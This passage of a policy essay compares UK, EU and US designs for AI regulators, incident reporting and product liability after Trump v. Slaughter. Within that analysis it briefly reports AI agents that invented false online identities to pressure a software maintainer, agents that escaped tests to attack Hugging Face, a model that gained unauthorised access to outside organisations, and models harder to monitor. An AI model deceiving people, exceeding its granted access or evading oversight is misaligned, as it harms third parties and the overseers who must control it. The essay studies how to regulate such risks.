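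The eighth gap is most serious for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. A regulator cannot recall these files once thousands of people have downloaded them, so it would have to examine such a model before release. It would also need stronger evidence of safety than for a model the developer can switch off.

The committee also suggests that Britain may need five kinds of measure together: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would let a regulator respond to dangers Parliament had not foreseen. But unless someone explained what the duty required, a developer might learn only after an accident that it had broken the law.

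Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new oversight body in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wanted this body to have real powers and to cover the entire AI supply chain. That is a much wider job than overseeing frontier developers. A body responsible for both an employer's biased recruitment software and a model that can break into company networks could easily neglect one of them, because they raise different problems.

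### Should AISI become the regulator?

The first argument for keeping AISI separate from the regulator is that companies would cooperate less if it had regulatory powers, because they have more to lose by showing an unfinished model to someone who can block its release. OpenAI gave METR, which had no power to punish it, richer evidence about the Hugging Face attack than California says it obtained by subpoena. If AISI could issue fines, developers' lawyers would probably supervise every conversation with its researchers.

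Separation protects this openness only if the law limits what AISI passes on to the regulator. Developers would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on everything, but a complete ban on sharing could leave AISI unable to warn the one body that could act on a serious danger. A reasonable rule would require AISI to report imminent dangers and the results of mandatory tests, but keep the rest of its voluntary research confidential.

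A separate regulator would also help protect scientific judgement. A researcher can report that a result is uncertain, but a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a release. If the same person did both, the expected decision could influence the finding. Someone who wanted to avoid a fight with a powerful company might describe a borderline result as reassuring, and someone who wanted the model stopped might exaggerate the risk.

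The third reason is the conflict of interest that the FAA faced after the 737 MAX crashes. If AISI approved models, it would have to judge its own approvals. AISI can also cause an incident. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in one AISI test, an agent with internet access created false online identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve its code. The attempt failed, and no harm was identified. If it had succeeded, AISI would have been responsible as the agent's operator, so another body should have investigated.

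However, a separate regulator would also need experts, and few people can test frontier models. Hiring them from AISI would weaken the institute whose tests the regulator relied on, but without them the regulator could not tell a good test from a bad one. Developers might also have to answer the same questions from both bodies.

Delay is a more serious problem. If the regulator spent a month asking AISI to clarify a test result, millions of people could be using the model before anyone made a decision. Merging the two bodies would remove that step, although the merged body could still be slow.

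The better arrangement is for a separate regulator to make the decisions and for AISI to do the testing. The regulator could order a developer to provide a model, have AISI run the required tests, and decide by a fixed deadline. It would need a small technical staff to question AISI's results, and could borrow AISI researchers who had not worked on the case. This would avoid building a second laboratory, but AISI's dealings with developers would be less informal whenever a test was mandatory.

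Some politicians reject a single AI regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, told a Lords debate in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply a common set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This approach makes sense for a hospital diagnostic system, since a medical regulator already understands patients and clinical evidence. It works less well for a model that escapes from a developer's own test, because the incident may not involve a hospital, bank or other regulated operator.

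Any British regulator would also have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could restrict a model's use at home, but it could not easily stop a company from training it in California. A developer that disliked the rules might delay its British release or stop sharing unreleased models with AISI. These are reasons to coordinate with other countries and to make the British process quick enough that companies gain little by avoiding it.

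### The government's position

For most of this period, the government preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, and she described its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said that existing rules at the point of use should cover the vast majority of AI systems, while AISI built up evidence about risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

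The government became more open to legislation after the summer's incidents. eWeek reported that in August the government was considering a legal requirement for testing before release. In September Narayan, by then minister for AI, told the Commons business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* reported that ministers still disagreed about how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026).

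On 30 November Burnham proposed four international principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check that developers are managing the risks, and AI should serve the public good. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies. Burnham wants to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office called for urgent international agreement on the principles but did not announce a dedicated British AI bill.

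A good argument for seeking international agreement first is that an agreement including the United States and China would reach companies that British law cannot, and would save developers from conflicting demands from different countries. But negotiations could take years, and governments might agree only on principles too vague to enforce. In a letter to Burnham, AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

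Britain could act on some of the principles without waiting for the G20. Parliament could require developers that offer models in Britain to report serious incidents, protect employees who speak to AISI, and give a public body the right to test models before their release in Britain. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A matching duty on developers would help investigators learn about a dangerous agent from the company that built it as well as from the hospital it attacked.

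## The EU AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union already has the powers that British committees want. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a frontier model for testing, restrict its sale and fine its developer. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs who pays when a defective product, including software, injures someone. National courts apply that law, so the bodies that test AI systems have no role in deciding compensation.

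The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

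### Who oversees what

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on sale and can order them off the market. These authorities will oversee most high-risk systems. For AI in a medical device, the authority is normally the country's existing medical device regulator.

Notified bodies are organisations, many of them private, that national authorities approve to check products such as lifts, toys and pacemakers before sale. They are the closest European equivalent to the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act.

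The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. The Omnibus also put it in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities generally still oversee diagnostic software, even if its developer also built the underlying model.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

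### Who assesses a system before sale

Developers will assess many high-risk systems themselves.

| System | Who assesses it | Who chooses and pays an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer | No outside assessor |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | Usually the developer |
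| Most diagnostic software | A notified body, under medical device law | The developer |
| Biometric systems under the AI Office that need outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission | The Commission chooses; the developer pays |

A notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and may not advise the developer on the product. But like an IVO, it still has a financial reason to be lenient. Medical device law requires a manufacturer applying to a notified body to disclose any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused, so it cannot quietly try one assessor after another.

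The Omnibus goes further for systems under the AI Office. The Commission chooses the notified body and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but cannot reward leniency with more business. This is close to the government assignment that would improve the FRONTIER Act. It will apply to very few systems, however, because developers assess most other systems themselves and national authorities oversee most regulated products.

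The Omnibus also leaves older designs outside the high-risk rules. A developer that first sells a system before the relevant deadline can keep selling new copies without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy diagnostic software in 2031 that nobody had assessed under the AI Act, though a notified body would normally have checked it under medical device law.

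### How independent the authorities are

The Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires member states to give them adequate money and staff. But it sets no rules on who appoints their heads or when a government may dismiss them, so the authorities' formal independence will vary from country to country.

The AI Office has less formal independence. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. No statute gives its head a protected term. In this respect, it resembles the ministry-run regulators at the bottom of Gilardi's index.

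The comparison is slightly unfair, because EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This protects the Office from a member state that wants to favour a national developer, but not from the Commission's own priorities, which include promoting European AI and managing trade relations with the United States. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak urged the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. Her remark does not prove that trade affected any decision about a model, but a separate agency would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

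Staffing is a more immediate weakness. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues thought the EU might need.

A scientific panel provides some outside scrutiny. Under *Article 68* of the Act, its members must be independent of every AI developer. They can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. But the Commission selects the panel's members and decides whether to act on their alerts.

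### Powers over general-purpose models

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

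- It can request documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
- It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
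- It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would remove two weaknesses of METR's inquiry at OpenAI, because the Commission could choose both the experts and the questions. The experts would have to meet the same independence conditions as the scientific panel. But developers can release a model without the Commission approving or evaluating it first.

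Three civil society groups, joined by MEPs and researchers, point out in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about computing use and test results.

### What the Commission did in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that there were more than thirty recipients and that some requests concerned safety and others copyright. The Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help it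 learn what developers leave out of their replies.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

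In early December, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its enforcement powers had begun only after the Hugging Face attack, which explains some of the delay, but METR had published its findings more than three months earlier.

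The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The case against OpenAI may be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, than for the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. If the exemption covers both models, the Commission would have no powers until after the stage at which these agents escaped.

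### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, but not near misses. It must report once it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The developer can send an incomplete report first. A hospital or other operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer immediately.

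Requiring only a reasonable likelihood partly avoids the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in American state laws, under which developers may not have to report an incident until they understand it. But the reporting duty depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little effect before December 2027.

Reports about most high-risk systems go to the national market surveillance authority, while reports about systems under the AI Office go to that office first. Medical devices mostly follow their own reporting law, which has similar deadlines. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice accept fixed deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

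After an incident, the developer of a high-risk system has to investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, the developer may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A similar rule for general-purpose models might have preserved the early messages that OpenAI erased.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and it can demand further evidence. But it investigates to enforce the law, so a developer has reason to be guarded about what it shares. The AI Act does not create a separate accident investigator.

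### What an injured person has to prove

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover older products.

Liability under the directive is strict, so a defendant can be liable without having been careless. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

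Under the new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. A developer that still controls the software remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates.

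This closes much of the gap Matthias saw in the adaptive lift case, at least for compensation. The manufacturer could owe damages for an injury even if it had not foreseen what the lift would learn. It could escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses a customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

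The developer usually holds the evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
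- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the harm, or both. The developer can rebut each presumption.

If an authority finds that software breached a safety requirement, a victim can therefore use that finding in court to seek a presumption of defect. The Omnibus's delay makes this harder, because diagnostic software first sold in 2027 will not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless its design later changes significantly. A patient harmed by that software would have to rely on a breach of another law, such as medical device law.

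The AI Office may use the evidence it collects when investigating AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it cannot simply give its file to an injured person's lawyer. It must publish any decision that a company broke the rules, but victims may wait years for one.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses software, first sold in 2027, to look for tumours in chest scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear. A year later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the original scan, and the patient needs much harsher treatment.

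The mistake alone does not prove that the software was defective. According to its instructions, the software misses 5 tumours in every 100, and doctors may reasonably use a tool with that error rate. But a second radiologist's report makes the claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose its test results, which show that the software misses 15 tumours in every 100 on the type of scanner this hospital uses.

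If 5 of those 15 tumours would have been missed anyway, the chance that the extra errors explain this patient's missed diagnosis is:

(15 − 5) / 15 ≈ 67 percent

The test results are strong evidence of a defect. A late diagnosis is a typical result of missing a tumour, so the court could presume causation. The developer could try to show that the software would have missed this tumour on any scanner, or that earlier treatment would not have helped. If the developer had refused to disclose the results, the court would have presumed a defect.

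Suppose the damages are €300,000 and the fault lay in a component from another company. The developer and the supplier are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full sum from either. If the supplier is bankrupt, the developer pays everything.

Even if the hospital was also at fault, perhaps because its radiologist skipped a required second reading, that does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If national law lets the developer recover a share from the hospital, and a court sets that share at 30 percent, the hospital would pay the developer €90,000. The patient does not have to wait for the companies and the hospital to settle their dispute.

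### The dispute over the presumptions

In *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, the consumer organisation BEUC lists the revised directive among its successes. During the negotiations, BEUC wanted the directive to go further and make producers prove that their products were not defective. Industry groups objected that the presumptions already came close to reversing the burden of proof, and that disclosure could encourage weak claims and expose trade secrets.

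The presumption against a developer that withholds evidence is the easiest to defend, because the developer can avoid it by complying with the court's order. The presumption for technically complex products is harder on developers, because a company may disclose everything and still be unable to explain why its model made a particular error. But the patient is even less able to explain it, and the developer chose to sell a system whose errors it could not explain. Courts will need to apply the likelihood test strictly, or a developer could have to pay for illnesses that its software did not affect.

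### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not make a hospital liable merely for using defective software. A patient suing the hospital has to rely on national law and usually has to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered developers and operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a patient proved that the hospital had ignored the software's instructions, for example, the court could have presumed that this caused the software's harmful output, as long as the link was reasonably likely.

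The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook, as Stanciuc reported. But the Act does not compensate victims, and the fines the AI Office imposes on AI systems go into the EU's general budget.

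The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company, and most of the agents that attacked it ran on a model that OpenAI had not put on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

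## US proposals for an AI agency after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the last century, Congress could make a regulator more formally independent than the EU's AI Office by putting it under a board of commissioners and forbidding the president to dismiss them over policy. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not do this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their reasoning covers almost any agency with power over companies, including the AI regulators that members of Congress proposed in 2026.

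### How the protection worked

Statutes usually gave commissioners fixed, staggered terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On a board of five with one term ending each year, a new president would not fill a majority of seats until the third year in office unless someone left early, but a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can remove all five on the first day.

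The Court had upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC commissioners in 1935. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. In 1926 the Court had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, so Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. But the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that the FTC mostly helped Congress, by writing reports and filling in the details of laws, and the courts, by hearing cases. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

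### What the Court decided

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct but told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 precedent.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates because nobody can enforce every law alone. Since they use the president's power, Roberts argued, the president must be able to remove them, or voters would not know whom to hold responsible. He also relied on the First Congress, which concluded after debate in 1789 that the president could remove the heads of the new departments.

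Roberts identified three executive powers at the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases itself, and suing companies. An AI regulator that set testing requirements, ordered developers to halt a release and fined them would need much the same powers. The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power, but Roberts wrote that an agency exercises that power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

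Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies. She argued that presidents already had plenty of influence, because they often chose an agency's chair, shaped its budget, and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. She also pointed out that other protections depend on limits on removal. A law that reserves seats for the opposition achieves little if the president can fire everyone who holds them, and the FTC has only two commissioners left.

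Roberts answered the practical argument by saying that an agency shielded from the president tends to come under the influence of Congress instead. The warning is fair, but a commissioner who has to satisfy many legislators from two parties is harder to control than one whom the president can dismiss at will.

### The Federal Reserve exception

The Court treated the central bank differently. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, five justices let her keep her post while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote that opinion too. He found the governors' protection from removal constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control.

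The ruling also sets out what a fair dismissal requires when an official is protected from removal. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The courts could then review whether the charges were serious enough to justify dismissal.

An AI regulator has no predecessor from 1791, so it could not easily claim the same exception. Yet a president might want a favoured company's model approved before its rival's, just as a president might want lower interest rates before an election, which is a good reason to protect a central bank. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority's answer rests mainly on history. She also asked what would happen if Congress gave the Federal Reserve jobs that the early banks never had. Congress therefore could not count on protecting an AI regulator by putting it inside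 the Federal Reserve.

### Does an investigator exercise executive power?

An accident investigator has a better claim to protection than a regulator because it does not give companies orders. Roberts left some room for this argument. He cited a 1976 case in which the Court said that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might merely help Congress to legislate. But elsewhere he listed investigative power among those that are plainly executive. One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish inquiries that inform Congress from those that prepare a prosecution. Sotomayor, however, named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

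The first test came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation but moved it out in 1974 because its investigations might embarrass other agencies. Congress found that no agency could do these investigations properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of government. The board has five members, at most three from one party, and the law gave them the same protection from removal as FTC commissioners.

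On the evening of 5 May 2025, the White House emailed Alvin Brown, the Democratic vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), to end his appointment. The email gave no reason, according to Democracy Forward's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed on Brown's behalf. The NTSB cut off his access the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that experts could not remember anyone ever being fired from the board.

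Brown argued that the NTSB cannot regulate anyone or enforce its own recommendations, so its members do not exercise substantial executive power. He also alleged racial discrimination. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on 31 October 2026. She held that under *Slaughter*, NTSB members exercise executive power and Congress cannot protect them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Brown v. Trump*. She left Brown free to refile the discrimination claim.

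This is one trial judge's ruling. Besides investigating, the NTSB hears appeals from people whose certificates the FAA has refused, suspended or revoked, and deciding such cases is executive work under *Slaughter*. Congress could improve an AI accident investigator's legal position by leaving appeals out of its job. Leaving out the power to demand evidence, which METR lacked at OpenAI, would be much harder.

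Congress could instead place the investigator in its own branch of government. *Slaughter* lets Congress create independent agencies to help with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. An AI investigator there could report on accidents and recommend laws, but could not order a company to do anything. It would also depend on Congress for its budget and its head, so it would need protection from legislators whose districts contain a large developer.

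The NTSB's membership changed before the courts ruled on its legal protection. In February 2026 the Senate voted 50–45 to give Brown's seat to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and executive at American Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). His airline experience is useful, but he may have to stand aside when the board investigates an accident involving his former employer. In March the White House fired a second member, the Republican Todd Inman. It alleged misconduct involving alcohol, while he called the dismissal a "political hit job", according to Funk's *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (2026). Inman may have deserved to be fired, but a hearing of the kind the Court required for Cook would have let him answer the allegation first.

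### Who could overrule an AI regulator

The 2026 proposals differ considerably in their formal design. Representative Ro Khanna proposed an independent commission, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a cabinet agency. A Senate draft included a power to block models. The Treasury backed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a version of the same idea.

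| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could dismiss or overrule them after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's commission | Several commissioners | The president could probably dismiss them, even if the law forbade it |
| Sanders's cabinet agency | A cabinet secretary | The president could dismiss the secretary at will |
| Senate draft | Officials with power to block a model | The president could probably dismiss the officials in charge |
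| FINRA-style bodies | A self-regulatory body | A federal agency, such as the SEC, would need the power to overrule it |

*Slaughter* removes the largest difference between Khanna's commission and Sanders's agency. A commission would still have some advantages because its members vote. A member who disagrees can publish a dissent, and the president would have to dismiss several people to be sure of the result. The advantage of a cabinet secretary is that voters would know the president was in charge.

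The power to block models is the one most needed in an emergency and the easiest to misuse. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, but warned that presidents would now control many agencies at once. He wrote that a company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule from a second and a penalty from a third. A regulator could hold up a model for more tests because its developer had criticised the president, while letting a competitor's go on sale. A president could also order a regulator to ignore a bad test result, which would be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same weakness, since a Secretary of Commerce would issue them.

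When the Supreme Court strikes down a ban on dismissing commissioners, it usually leaves the rest of the law in place. A commission designed to be independent would then keep all its powers but take direction from the White House. Congress would find it hard to take those powers back, because the president could veto the bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. To avoid this, Congress could make the commission's power to block AI models expire after a few years unless Congress votes to renew it.

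A FINRA-style body would give the president less direct control over each decision, but it would depend on the developers it oversees. The president could not dismiss its staff and would have to work through the SEC. The SEC would need real authority over the body, however. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

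The SEC also shows that formal and actual independence can differ. No statute expressly protects its commissioners from dismissal, yet Gorsuch noted that they had generally been independent in practice, and presidents respected that custom. Since January 2025, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes did protect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI regulator should therefore not rely on custom alone.

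### The federal bodies that already exist

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, much as AISI has in Britain. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. *Slaughter* changes little for CAISI, because the president could already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. Its researchers can still do careful work, but they cannot stop a release under a voluntary agreement, and their superiors must also promote American business.

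The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence chief can see secret evidence about foreign models and attacks that a civilian tester might miss. But intelligence agencies also use AI, so the task force would be badly placed to investigate an accident if one of them was operating the system. It would also have reasons to keep its findings secret, even when hospitals or other developers needed to learn from them.

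### A private standards board

The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argues that no federal AI agency can now be independent, and prefers a private standards board. He is close to right that the law can't guarantee an agency's independence from the president, since *Slaughter* almost certainly lets the president dismiss the people who run any agency that can give developers orders. But such an agency can still be independent of developers, and a private board could easily depend on them even if it were protected from the president.

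The Financial Accounting Standards Board is a precedent for an AI standards board. It is a private body whose members the president cannot dismiss, and it writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. The SEC recognises those rules. Since 2002 a compulsory levy on companies with publicly traded securities has funded the board, so no single company can punish it by withholding money. An AI board funded the same way could write standards for testing models and update them faster than Congress could.

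Someone would still have to enforce the standards, because developers could ignore them if the board only published them. If a federal agency enforced them, the president could influence the agency, which might also stop recognising the board's work. Congress could give the board its own power to punish developers, but courts might then treat it as part of the government. This happened to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up as a private corporation to inspect auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' extra protection from dismissal.

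A private board is therefore most useful for technical questions, such as how to measure whether a model can break into a company network. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether the public should accept the risk of releasing that model.

### The case for presidential control

That decision involves values as well as evidence, and Roberts's argument about accountability applies to it with some force. Suppose a commission blocked a model because it might help criminals, even though it could also speed up medical research. The delay would harm millions of people. If they disagreed with the decision, they could vote against a president who had supported it, but not against five commissioners with protected terms. A president who can replace commissioners can also correct them when they are wrong, overcautious or too close to the companies they oversee.

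Accountability to voters works less well for factual findings. An election cannot settle whether a model deceived its testers. Voters also have many other concerns, and may never hear that an official softened a report to keep a job. A better design would let the president's appointee make the final decision but require the testers to publish their findings first, so that a president who overruled them would have to do so openly.

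A related objection is that a powerful regulator would hold back AI, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held back nuclear power. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Regulation made projects slower and more expensive, but the slump also had other causes. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, construction costs rose, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public.

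The comparison is a good argument against requiring a licence for every AI product. A small company could not wait years for permission, and a model delayed by even one year would be out of date. The comparison is a weaker argument against testing the most capable models from a few very large developers. A fixed deadline would limit the delay, as long as the law also specified what would happen if the regulator missed it.

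### What can still restrain a president

Congress can still write procedures that make an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require at least one minority member to agree. If the president fired both minority members, the remaining three could not act.

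If the commission has too few members to vote, the safety risk depends on what happens by default. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, a president could let every model through by leaving seats empty. If they need approval first, empty seats would stop every release, including harmless ones. A sensible compromise would let routine releases go ahead after a set deadline but hold back any model that had failed a specified safety test until the commission voted.

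Courts provide another check. A developer can ask a judge to overturn an order that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers, and federal law generally requires agencies to explain their decisions. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let agencies impose fines without a jury or claim major powers from vague statutes, so Congress would have to spell out an AI regulator's power to block models. Judicial review protects developers from unfair orders better than it protects the public from inaction, because judges rarely force an agency to act. Courts are also slow. Brown's case lasted almost 17 months, and his term would have ended two months after the ruling.

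An expert panel could examine the evidence before the regulator decided, and publish its advice. The president might be able to replace the panel's members too, so it would help if bodies outside the White House, such as scientific academies, nominated them. Congress could also hold hearings or cut the budget of an agency that punished the president's critics. Budget cuts are a clumsy remedy, though, because they would also reduce the agency's testing.

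States are the check that a president controls least, because a president cannot dismiss state officials such as California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive for developers, and state officials can favour local companies or pursue unpopular ones to win votes. Even so, *Slaughter* makes it riskier for Congress to replace the duties states impose on developers with a single federal system. Under that system, if the president told the federal regulator to leave a developer alone, no state could make that developer submit to an audit or report an accident.

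## Certificates that change who pays for an accident

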